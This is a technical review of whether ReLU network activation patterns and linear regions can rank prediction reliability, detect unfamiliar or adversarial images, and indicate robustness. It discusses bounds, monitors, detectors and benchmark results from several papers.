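Each pattern has three others at distance 1, three at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so the weights from one training point to all eight patterns add up to 1 + 3(0.607) + 3(0.135) + 0.011 = 3.24. The weights from all ten points add up to 32.4. Region 111 receives 8 + 2(0.607) = 9.21 of this total, so P(111) = 9.21/32.4 = 0.285. The factor √(ln 20 / 20) is 0.387, and dividing it by P gives the penalty term.

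| Pattern | Training points | P(h) | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 8 | 0.285 | 1.36 |
| 110 | 2 | 0.212 | 1.83 |
| 101 and 011 | 0 | 0.158 each | 2.45 |
| 100 and 010 | 0 | 0.071 each | 5.46 |
| 001 (impossible) | 0 | 0.034 | 11.3 |
| 000 | 0 | 0.011 | 34.8 |

If the network classifies all ten points correctly, the smoothed error is zero everywhere and the bound equals the penalty. All the penalties exceed 1, so none can serve as an error rate. The bound can still rank inputs, and it rates an input in region 000 as much less reliable than one in region 111.

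Densities differ less between regions as the width ρ increases. With ρ = 1, the density of 111 is 26 times that of 000, but with ρ = 2 it is 2.6 times. A very wide weighting would give every region the same score. A very narrow one would be more precise because it would rely only on the most similar patterns, but it would leave most regions with almost no density. Theory does not determine the best width, so Ji and colleagues chose ρ and δ by trying several values on validation images.

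### Why the theorem does not support the ranking

The theorem limits a region's smoothed error, which can be very different from the region's true error. In the example, the smoothed error of region 000 depends only on mistakes in regions 111 and 110, so the network could be wrong on every input in region 000 without changing that region's smoothed error.

Ji and colleagues introduce the smoothed error as a weighted average of the errors in different regions, but the weights for a given region don't add up to 1, so the result isn't on the scale of an error rate. If the network misclassified all ten training points, the smoothed error would be 1.51 for region 111 and 0.067 for region 000. The smoothed error goes to zero far from the training data because all the weights do.

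The penalty rises far from the data only because of a loose step in the proof. The proof replaces each ratio k(h, g_n)/w(g_n) with its upper limit, 1/P(h). For region 000 this limit is 90, but the actual ratios are 0.018 for the points in 111 and 0.26 for those in 110. All of these ratios are known constants, so one can put them directly into Hoeffding's inequality. The penalty is then

√( (ln(2/δ) / 2) · Σ_n [k(h, g_n) / (N w(g_n))]² ).

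This gives 0.59 for region 111 and 0.046 for region 000, which reverses the ranking. The tighter bound is correct, since the smoothed error is small far from the data, but it would be a poor measure of reliability. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a network makes more mistakes in regions of low density. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose because it assumes a worst case, but they don't discuss how this affects the ranking.

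The theorem also assumes the network is fixed before the training examples are drawn. But training fits the network to those examples, so the network usually makes fewer errors on them than on new ones. Computing the smoothed error on held-out examples would avoid this problem.

The theorem doesn't cover shifted data, because the hypothetical datasets it considers have the same mix of regions, and the same distribution within each region, as the real one. For a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, images of house numbers meet neither condition, so any evidence that they can be detected has to come from experiments.

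For networks of realistic size, the bound's numerical value is too large to be meaningful. For example, with a layer of only 100 units, a width of 16, δ = 0.001 and 42,500 training examples, the penalty exceeds 10^19 for every pattern if the calculation includes all 2^100 of them. Ji and colleagues used the logarithm of the bound to make such values manageable. Turning the ranking into an error rate would require separate calibration on labelled data.

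### Tests on image networks

Ji and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five random seeds for each combination of network and dataset. They used 42,500 images from each dataset for training and another 7,500 for validation. They chose the width and δ by how well the score found mistakes on familiar validation images, so no unfamiliar images influenced the settings.

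In one of two simplifications to the method, they recorded the on/off states of only the last ReLU layer. The sets of inputs that share these states are larger than linear regions, so the network can be nonlinear inside them. The theorem still holds for these larger sets.

Second, the method counts every possible string of bits as a region, including strings that no input can produce, like 001 in the example. This makes the calculation feasible because, with M units, every pattern has C(M, b) others at distance b, so one short sum replaces a sum over 2^M patterns. The densities all have the same denominator, so it doesn't affect their order. When the smoothed errors are negligible, the method therefore ranks an input by the sum of exp(−D²/(2ρ²)) over all the training images.

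The choice of δ suggests that the smoothed errors contributed little. A smaller δ gives more weight to the density term, and the smallest value tried, 0.001, worked best on the validation images in 17 of the 20 training runs.

The main baselines were softmax confidence and the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Another baseline was cluster distance, the distance from an image's internal features to the nearest cluster of training features. The table gives AUROCs for finding mistakes on familiar test images and for distinguishing SVHN's house numbers from familiar images.

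| Training data and network | Task | Region score | Entropy | Softmax confidence | Cluster distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Mistakes | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Mistakes | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | Mistakes | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | Mistakes | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | House numbers | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.850 | 0.870 |
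| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | House numbers | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | House numbers | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.776 | 0.561 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | House numbers | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.810 |

The region score beat entropy at predicting mistakes on familiar images for only one of the four networks. It did better on unfamiliar images, beating entropy for three of the four networks in the table, and for all four when the images came from the other CIFAR dataset. The largest gain was for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 on house numbers, where the region score reached 0.915 and entropy 0.858, but some of the other gains were about 0.01 or less.

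The paper's summary makes the region score look slightly better at finding mistakes than it was. It gives the average shortfall from the best method as 0.006 for the region score and 0.002 for entropy. These figures match the averages for the two CIFAR-10 networks alone. Across all four networks, the average shortfalls are 0.011 and 0.003. The region score still has the better overall average when detecting unfamiliar images counts as much as finding mistakes.

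Similar AUROCs don't show whether the region score and the softmax output contain different information. If both flag the same images, a user gains nothing by adding the region score. One could test this by comparing images with equal entropy, much as Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps between logits.

### Accuracy after rejecting inputs

Ji and colleagues also measured how accurate the networks are when they don't have to classify every image. For each score, they set 1,000 thresholds, rejected the images beyond each one and calculated the accuracy on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy over the thresholds, as they define it, for familiar test images.

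| Network | Accuracy on all images | With region score | With entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 92.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 72.9% | 90.2% | 91.6% |

The gain of up to 20 percentage points in the paper's abstract comes from VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where the gain with entropy was 19 points. The reported gain is an average that includes strict thresholds at which the network answers for very few images, so a user who can reject only one image in ten should expect a smaller improvement.

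On this measure, softmax confidence averaged only 83.2% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, which is below the accuracy with no rejection, even though it had the best AUROC of any method (0.895). The likely cause is that the thresholds are evenly spaced along each score's range. If a network gives most images a confidence of almost exactly 1, even the strictest threshold below 1 accepts most of them. The calculated area then misses the part of the curve where the network accepts few images, so AUROC is the fairer comparison here.

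The region score has the advantage that it can be computed for any ReLU network, including one that predicts a number. Entropy requires class probabilities, which such a network doesn't normally provide. However, the experiments covered only classifiers.

### Which unfamiliar images look reliable

The region score tends to accept unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes. Ji and colleagues ranked 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images using a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are mostly animals and vehicles. The images the score rated as reliable came mostly from groups such as carnivores, other mammals and vehicles. A class's unreliability correlated with its dissimilarity to CIFAR-10 at 0.51, compared with 0.43 for dropout, the next best method, and 0.25 for entropy.

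They take this as a sign that the score meaningfully measures familiarity. The same result is a drawback for a user who wants to reject everything outside the ten classes, because the network is likely to give an animal of an unknown species a plausible wrong label.

### Boundaries crossed more than once

Gaines and Bi specifically criticize this score for using Hamming distance, which misses repeated crossings of the same unit's boundary. They propose using path length in the connectivity graph instead.

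The choice between Hamming distance and path length can matter a great deal. In the earlier network with one input, the patterns 011 and 111 differ by one bit, but their regions are three crossings apart. With a width of 1, a training point in one region has a weight of 0.61 in the other under Hamming distance, but only 0.011 under path length. A score based on Hamming distance can therefore treat a region as well supported when the training data is some distance away.

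Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, studied the same effect by following straight lines through input space. The distance from the starting point always grows along a straight line, but the Hamming distance from the starting pattern can fall. On the way from 011 to 111 in the one-input network, the Hamming distance rises to 2 and then drops back to 1. They prove that this can't happen in a network with one hidden layer. In their experiments with MNIST, larger networks showed the effect on a larger share of the lines between different digits. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates two regions that are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region between them.

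*Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) mistakenly equates the two distances, describing Hamming distance as the smallest number of linear regions that one must traverse between two inputs. In deep networks, Hamming distance is only a lower bound on the number of crossings.

The objection applies less to the experiments than to the theory, because Ji and colleagues used only the last ReLU layer. Each unit's boundary is a flat hyperplane in the space of features that feed this layer, so the Hamming distance is exactly the number of boundaries separating two feature vectors. The boundaries still bend in the space of images, and the objection would apply fully to a version of the score that used several layers.

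Gaines and Bi did not test whether path length predicts errors better. Path length would be hard to compute, since finding a shortest path requires searching a graph far too large to list, and the score depends on the distance to every training example. Counting the boundaries along a straight line between two inputs would give an upper limit on the path length, but doing this for 42,500 training images per prediction would still be slow.

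They also suggest that path length would allow an error bound that depends on the network's architecture and not on the input dimension, because the same is true of their limit on the graph's diameter. Such a bound would be extremely weak, because the penalty divides by a density that could be as small as the weight at the maximum distance. For three layers of eight units, the diameter limit is 9³ = 729 steps, and with a width of 16 the weight at that distance is about 10^−451.

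### Credibility scores and later work

Ji and colleagues presented the experiments at a 2022 conference on lifelong learning agents, and no replication appears to have been published. Related methods compare an input with the training data in other ways, often using the full activation values instead of on/off bits.

Lehmann and Ebner (2022), in *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, compress the activations of the training images at each layer of a network to two dimensions and then cluster them. They record which classes each cluster contains, ignoring classes that make up less than a chosen share of it. A new image falls into one cluster per layer. If no class is present in all of these clusters, the image's credibility is zero. Otherwise, for each class that is, they find the share of its held-out examples that fell into the same cluster as the image at each layer.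 They average these shares over the layers, giving more weight to layers whose clusters are dominated by one class. The image's credibility is the highest average for any class.

The cluster method was designed to be faster than deep k-nearest neighbours, an earlier method that searches for the most similar training images at every layer. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the cluster method took about 150 seconds and the earlier one took 681. The next table shows the average credibility of familiar images and of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network.

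| Method | Familiar images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 0.526 | 0.221 |
| Clusters, ignoring classes below 1% | 0.844 | 0.565 |
| Clusters, ignoring classes below 5% | 0.749 | 0.452 |
| Clusters, ignoring classes below 10% | 0.353 | 0.150 |

The averages differ in the right direction, but they don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap, so they aren't comparable to the AUROCs above. The cutoff also matters a great deal, since familiar images averaged lower credibility with the 10% cutoff than house numbers did with the 5% cutoff. The experiments covered unfamiliar and attacked images, but didn't test whether low credibility predicts mistakes on ordinary ones.

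*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) estimates which activation patterns are likely, without needing training examples close to each one. It models each class of MNIST digits as a Gaussian distribution and predicts which patterns that distribution is most likely to produce in a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. It then checks what share of the test images have one of the predicted patterns. It doesn't test whether the network's answers are right.

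Two papers from 2026 suggest that how well any such score works depends on the space in which it measures distance. *Decodable but Not Accessible*, which examines networks for skin lesions, argues that any training method that rearranges a network's internal features also changes the distance-based scores built on them, intentionally or not. The features may still contain the information needed to judge reliability, but in a form that distances do not capture.

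*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) tests confidence scores for models that predict how gene activity changes when an experimenter disturbs a cell. One score is the distance from the predicted response to the nearest response in the training data. A score based instead on distance between the model's internal representations of the disturbances was weaker in all 12 configurations, and its correlation with prediction quality was lower by 0.48 on average.

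## Can activation patterns detect unfamiliar or manipulated inputs?

Activation patterns can help detect inputs that are very different from the training data, but they are much less useful for inputs that resemble it. The simplest detectors flag inputs whose patterns are unlike those recorded in training. Newer ones also record how strongly the units respond, because an on/off bit is the same for a weak response as for an abnormally strong one. Patterns can also reveal some adversarial images, but an attacker can sometimes change the network's answer without changing the pattern.

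### Storing the patterns seen in training

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor with a yes-or-no output. After training, the network processes the training images again. For each class, the monitor stores the on/off pattern of one layer near the output for every correctly classified image, along with all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of these. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor warns if the image's pattern isn't in that class's set.

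The sets can be very large. For a layer of 40 units, 821 patterns lie within distance 2 of any one pattern. Cheng and colleagues therefore store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another and ends in yes or no. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the set contains. To widen a set by one bit, the program replaces each bit in turn with a wildcard, so the pattern 001 becomes *01, 0*1 and 00*. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so for wider layers the monitor checks only the units that most influence the class.

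When the monitor warns depends heavily on the chosen distance. In the network with seven regions, suppose the training examples of class A lie in regions 111 and 110. With a distance of 0, the monitor warns whenever the network predicts A in region 100 or 101. With a distance of 1, it never warns about A, because 100 and 101 each differ from a stored pattern by one bit and the network predicts A in no region outside these four.

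The next table shows the same effect in two real networks, tested on labelled validation images. The MNIST monitor covers a layer of 40 units. The traffic-sign monitor covers only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the 84 units in its layer.

| Data | Allowed distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
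| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A larger distance makes each warning more meaningful but misses more errors. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so the monitor caught about 69% of the errors at distance 0, 37% at distance 1 and 16% at distance 2. Over the same range, the share of correct answers it flagged fell from 6.9% to 0.4%. (The same calculation doesn't work for stop signs, because the paper gives the error rate only for the whole traffic-sign network.)

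As Cheng and colleagues emphasize, a warning always means that the pattern is outside the stored set, but the network's answer may still be right. At distance 2 on MNIST, more than two thirds of the warnings were for correct answers. They also propose treating frequent warnings as a sign that the data has changed since training, but they tested the monitor only on familiar kinds of image. They did not compare it with softmax confidence.

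### Distance to the nearest stored pattern

A graded score keeps more information than a yes-or-no check. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) score an image by the Hamming distance from its activation pattern to the nearest training pattern in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. Unlike the density score of Ji and colleagues, this distance does not depend on how many other training examples are nearby or whether the network classified them correctly.

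Most image networks are convolutional, which makes their activation patterns very long. Each filter in a convolutional layer computes a value at every position in the image, and the resulting grid of values is called a channel. Olber and colleagues keep only the largest value in each channel and set the bit to 1 if that value exceeds a chosen percentile. The theory of linear regions motivates this method, but two images with the same bits can lie in different regions, because each bit records whether a response is strong rather than whether a ReLU is on.

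Each test of the detector used three datasets: one of familiar images, one of unfamiliar images for tuning the detector, and one of different unfamiliar images for testing it. Keeping the last two separate shows whether the detector recognizes only the kind of unfamiliar image used to tune it. The tests covered 308 such combinations of seven datasets.

With a VGG16 network, the method's average AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for softmax confidence. With a ResNet50, the method scored 0.857 and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, scored 0.856. Olber and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison by their accuracy on the same 308 tests, so the small lead on ResNet50 is weak evidence that the method is better than ODIN.

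The average for VGG16 also hides large differences between datasets. Pattern distance scored 0.929 and ODIN 0.749 when the familiar images came from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but ODIN did better with CIFAR-10, scoring 0.915 against 0.836 for pattern distance.

The method checks every training pattern, but it is fast because it compares bits. It took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG16, whereas the Mahalanobis distance took 217.

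### Boxes around activation values

The activation pattern stops changing far out along a ray, so any score based only on patterns is the same for the inputs (3, 1) and (1000, 1) in the small network.

*Outside the Box* (2019), by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, proposes recording ranges of activation values instead of bits. The method divides the training images of each class into clusters with similar activations in one layer. For each cluster, it stores every unit's smallest and largest values. These ranges form a box, the many-dimensional counterpart of a rectangle. A new image triggers a warning if its activations lie outside every box for the predicted class.

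Checking a box takes only two comparisons per unit. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more flexible shapes, including general polyhedra, and chose boxes partly because they are simpler to store, build and check. But a box around a long diagonal cluster is mostly empty, and the monitor accepts any input that falls in the empty part.

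### Counting how many bounds an input exceeds

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn the box check into a graded score and use activation patterns to form the clusters. In a fully connected network, the method has three steps:

- Within each class, group training examples whose activation patterns are a small Hamming distance apart.
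- For each group, record the smallest and largest value of every hidden unit before its ReLU.
- For a new input, count how many of its values fall outside each box of the predicted class, and take the smallest count.

A count of zero means that at least one box contains the input. The method forms the groups by repeatedly merging the two clusters with the smallest distance between their most distant members. This favours compact clusters over long ones, so the boxes contain less empty space.

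For example, suppose that one cluster of class A in the small network contains the training points (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 3). The values before the ReLUs are x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 2, so the box requires

2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3,  1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3  and  1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 2 ≤ 3.

These conditions describe a four-sided area with corners (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3). The input (3, 3) is just outside because its third value is 4, so its count is 1. The input (1000, 1) violates the first and third conditions, so its count is 2, although it has the same activation pattern as all three training points.

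The score doesn't distinguish the input (10, 1) from (1000, 1), because both have a count of 2. A second version of the score adds up how far each value lies outside its range, which gives 13 for (10, 1) and 1,993 for (1000, 1).

### What the boxes look like in input space

Within one linear region, each bound of a box is a linear inequality in the input, so the inputs that satisfy all the bounds form a convex polyhedron. If a box contains inputs from several regions, they form one such polyhedron in each of those regions.

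If n units have a range that includes both negative and positive values, the box contains at most 2^n combinations of on and off states, and so at most 2^n pieces. Clustering by Hamming distance keeps n small, because the patterns in a cluster differ in few bits. In the example above, all three points have the pattern 111, so n is 0 and the accepted area is a single polygon.

Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that the pieces are bounded exactly when the rank of the first layer's weight matrix equals the number of inputs. They say this is almost always true because first layers usually have more units than inputs. But the condition is false for many of the networks discussed earlier, such as digit classifiers with 784 inputs and 200 or fewer units in the first layer. In such a network, an accepted piece is unbounded, but only in directions that have no effect on any of the network's values.

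They also prove that flipping one bit of a pattern changes the affine function's matrix by a rank-one matrix. In the small network, going from 110 to 111 changes the matrix from rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) to rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so only the first row of the difference is non-zero. They conclude that the network treats two inputs with similar patterns in subtly different ways. But rank counts the independent directions in which the matrix changes, not the size of the change, so flipping a single unit with large weights can change the matrix a lot.

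The polyhedral description applies only partly to the convolutional networks in the main experiments. For these networks, the method summarizes each channel by its largest value, its smallest value and the share of positions where it is on, and it clusters images by these shares instead of by individual bits. It also divides the vectors of largest values, smallest values and last-layer features by their lengths. Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the accepted pieces curved boundaries. Their only fully connected example is a two-dimensional illustration with 30 boxes and no detection results, so the benchmark tests a method inspired by linear regions, not the polyhedral version.

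### Results on a shared benchmark

The OpenOOD benchmark supplies trained networks and fixed sets of unfamiliar images so that researchers can compare detectors fairly. It separates "near" images, which resemble the familiar classes, from "far" images, which differ more (Genç, 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far images show digits, house numbers, textures and places.

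The table gives AUROCs for ResNets. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to similar training images in the network's feature space, and SCALE rescales the network's activations before computing a score. The last column is the box count averaged over all classes, weighted by softmax probability. ImageNet-200 has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | SCALE | Box count | Weighted box count |
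|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.965 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
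| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.711 | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

The box count beat softmax confidence on all four datasets for far images, but for near images it was worse on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Weighting by the softmax probabilities closed most of the gap on CIFAR-100 and made the boxes slightly better than softmax confidence on the two ImageNet datasets. Part of the final score's success on near images therefore comes from the softmax output.

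The AUROCs correspond to different rates of missed detections. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the weighted count wrongly accepts 20% of the far images for CIFAR-10 and 66% of the near images for ImageNet.

The SCALE results for CIFAR need some caution. For far images and CIFAR-10, the paper reports an overall average AUROC of 0.864, but its detailed results cover only three of the four image sets, and these average 0.951. Both averages can be right only if SCALE's AUROC on the missing set, MNIST, was about 0.60. More likely, the numbers come from different experiments, since Yahiaoui and colleagues took some results from the original papers and others from the benchmark's leaderboard.

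The boxes add little computation. For CIFAR-100, building them took 60 seconds, most of it spent running the network on the training images. Scoring the whole test set took 0.8 seconds beyond the time needed to run the network.

### What is lost when only on and off remain

Yahiaoui and colleagues also built boxes from one kind of information at a time, which allows a rough comparison between on/off states and response sizes. These are the AUROCs of the unweighted count.

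| Information in the boxes | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions that are on | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.721 |
| Smallest value in each channel | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Largest value in each channel | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| Features of the last hidden layer | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| All of these | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |

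On/off information worked best for far images and CIFAR-10, but was by far the worst for near images and CIFAR-100. This may be because similar classes activate the same channels and differ mainly in how strongly. The comparison isn't exact, because a share of positions averages many bits and so can take more values than a single bit. The method also divides each vector by its length, which removes the overall scale of the other values.

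The choice of layers had a similar effect. For CIFAR-100, adding values from four convolutional layers to those from the last hidden layer raised the AUROC for far images from 0.835 to 0.899 but lowered it for near images from 0.796 to 0.762. Clustering by on/off shares instead of last-layer features made little difference, so the link to activation patterns is probably not the main reason the method works.

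ReAct, a detector from 2021, uses the activation sizes that bits discard. Unfamiliar images sometimes produce abnormally strong responses in a few units, which make the network overconfident. ReAct clips every activation at a maximum value before computing the logits. In the small network, a maximum of 4 would reduce the hidden values at (1000, 1) from (1000, 1, 999) to (4, 1, 4), and A's lead from 1,997 to 6. The confidence would still be 0.998, so clipping makes the output less extreme but doesn't ensure low confidence.

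Strong responses can also be a sign of familiarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that familiar images are more likely than unfamiliar ones to produce a strong response at a few positions within a channel. Averaging over the channel hides these peaks, as does recording only whether the channel is on.

*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) argues against reducing units to two states. Its method multiplies each unit's value by a gradient that measures the unit's influence on the output. It then divides each unit's range of results into intervals and records how often training images fall into each one. A new image gets a high score if most units' results fall into intervals that were common in training.

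Coverage reached AUROCs on far images of 0.946 for CIFAR-10, 0.870 for CIFAR-100 and 0.953 for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, close to the results of the weighted box count. In one ImageNet test with a single layer, using the unit values alone wrongly accepted 35.7% of unfamiliar images, and including the gradient reduced this to 16.6%. Coverage did worse than softmax confidence on one kind of far image, photographs of places, where its AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.731 compared with 0.792.

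### Comparison with other recent detectors

Detectors that use a more broadly trained network can do considerably better on near images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and compares each image with text descriptions. The table lists its AUROCs next to those of the weighted box count.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Type | Weighted box count | CLIP-based detector |
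|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.898 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.770 | 0.842 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | Near | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Far | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Far | 0.880 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 0.974 | 0.967 |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O | Far | 0.915 | 0.937 |

The CLIP-based detector did better in every comparison except textures. But CLIP learned from a far wider range of images than a CIFAR classifier, so this doesn't show that text descriptions would work better than boxes on the same network. A user who only wants to reject unfamiliar images may still be better off with a second network, though patterns and boxes work with the classifier the user already has.

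*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the size of responses, without adding anything to the original classifier. It adds up a statistic such as each channel's largest value, after clipping, and multiplies an existing score by the total. Combined with ReAct, it reached an average AUROC of 0.976 for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. This result isn't directly comparable with the box count's 0.945, because the six sets of unfamiliar images differ from OpenOOD's far sets. *Catalyst* was only marginally better than SCALE at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

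Near images are difficult for ReAct too. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), ReAct's AUROC with an ImageNet ResNet-50 was about 0.95 on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, a far set, but about 0.73 on SSB-hard, a near set. With MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, its AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.62.

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Olber and colleagues tested their detectors on OpenOOD. Results for the closest substitute, the boxes built only from on/off shares, suggest that on/off information can compete with other methods on far images but does worse than them on near images when there are many similar classes.

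### Images altered to cause an error

Jamil, Liu and colleagues tested whether on/off bits reveal adversarial images. In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022), they compared the bits of attacked and unaltered images in a ResNet-50, picked out the bits that best distinguished the two groups, and combined them by a vote. In *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection* (2023), a simple classifier separated attacked from unaltered images with over 95% accuracy.

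A detector with 95% accuracy can still give mostly false warnings. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector misclassifies 5% of both normal and adversarial images, it will flag about 50 normal images for every adversarial one. Choosing bits by comparing the two groups also requires examples of adversarial images, so the chosen bits may not detect a new kind of attack.

Detection is harder when an attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool it along with the classifier. Such an attacker may not need to change the activation pattern, because the network can classify inputs in the same linear region differently. In the small network, the inputs (1.6, 2) and (1.4, 2) both lie in region 111, but the network assigns the first to A and the second to B. A detector that uses only the bits can't distinguish them.

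An attack can change a network's prediction without changing the activation pattern whenever the local decision boundary is closer to the input than the edge of its linear region. This was rare in the ordinary networks of Croce and colleagues, but common in their one-layer traffic-sign network after training to enlarge the margins. For almost every image, the smallest successful attack on that network leaves the pattern unchanged. Training that makes stability easier to prove can therefore make attacks harder to detect from activation patterns.

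A monitor that stores patterns separately for each class is more likely to detect an attack. If the attack changes the answer from A to B but leaves the pattern at 111, the monitor compares 111 with the patterns from class B's training examples and gives a warning unless one is the same or similar. But an attacker who knows this can keep altering the image until its pattern is typical of class B. Cheng and colleagues did not test their monitor on attacked images, so its resistance to them is unknown.

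## Do larger or fewer regions indicate a more reliable network?

Neither the size nor the number of a network's linear regions is a dependable measure of its reliability. In some experiments, region boundaries moved away from the data late in training while the network became harder to attack. But networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different regions, and some networks with few, large regions have learned nothing useful. Simpler quantities, such as how steeply the output changes around the data, may explain much of the link between regions and robustness.

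### Local complexity

Most of a network's regions lie where no realistic input falls, so a useful measure of reliability has to focus on the regions near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) measures the amount of region boundary per unit of volume. With two inputs, this is the length of boundary per unit of area.

A fixed boundary has no useful density at a single point, because a small enough ball around an input contains no boundary unless the input lies exactly on one. Patel and Montúfar therefore add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every hidden unit's offset, which shifts the boundaries slightly, and average over the noise. The density at x is

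f(x) = lim (ε → 0) E[boundary inside the ball of radius ε around x] / (volume of the ball).

The local complexity, LC, is the average of f(x) over the data. They show that it can be computed from gradients:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i E[‖∇z_i(x)‖ ρ_i(z_i(x))],

where z_i is the value of unit i before its offset, ρ_i is the probability density of its noisy switching point, and the sum leaves out units that cannot affect the output at x. A unit contributes most when it is close to switching and responds strongly to the input.

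In the network with seven regions and σ = 1, the density at (1, 1), which lies on the line x1 + x2 = 2, is 1.05. The unit h3 contributes 0.56 of this. At (3, 3), far from all three lines, the density is 0.009.

However, two networks with the same regions and outputs can differ in LC because they distribute their weights differently between layers. For example, halving the weights and offset that feed h3 and doubling the weight on its output leaves every boundary and output unchanged. But the same noise now moves h3's boundary twice as far, so h3's contribution to LC at (1, 1) falls to 0.28.

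### What low local complexity implies for robustness

Patel and Montúfar relate LC to the total variation, TV, which they define as the average length of the output's gradient over the data. A low TV means that the output is nearly flat around typical inputs. For a network with n layers, their bound rearranges to

TV ≤ (M / (n c)) · (LC + r).

The two quantities are related because both grow with the gradients of the hidden units. Here M limits how strongly the layers after any given one can amplify a change, c is a constant that depends on the noise, and r corrects for units that are far from switching, whose gradients affect the output but hardly count towards LC.

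Patel and Montúfar describe LC as an upper bound on the total variation, but the correction can be too large to ignore. A lack of boundaries shows that the slope is constant, but the slope can still be steep. Suppose that all the data for the small network lies close to (100, 100). No boundary is nearby, so LC is practically zero. But A's lead over B still changes by 2 for every unit of x1, which makes the TV of that lead 2.

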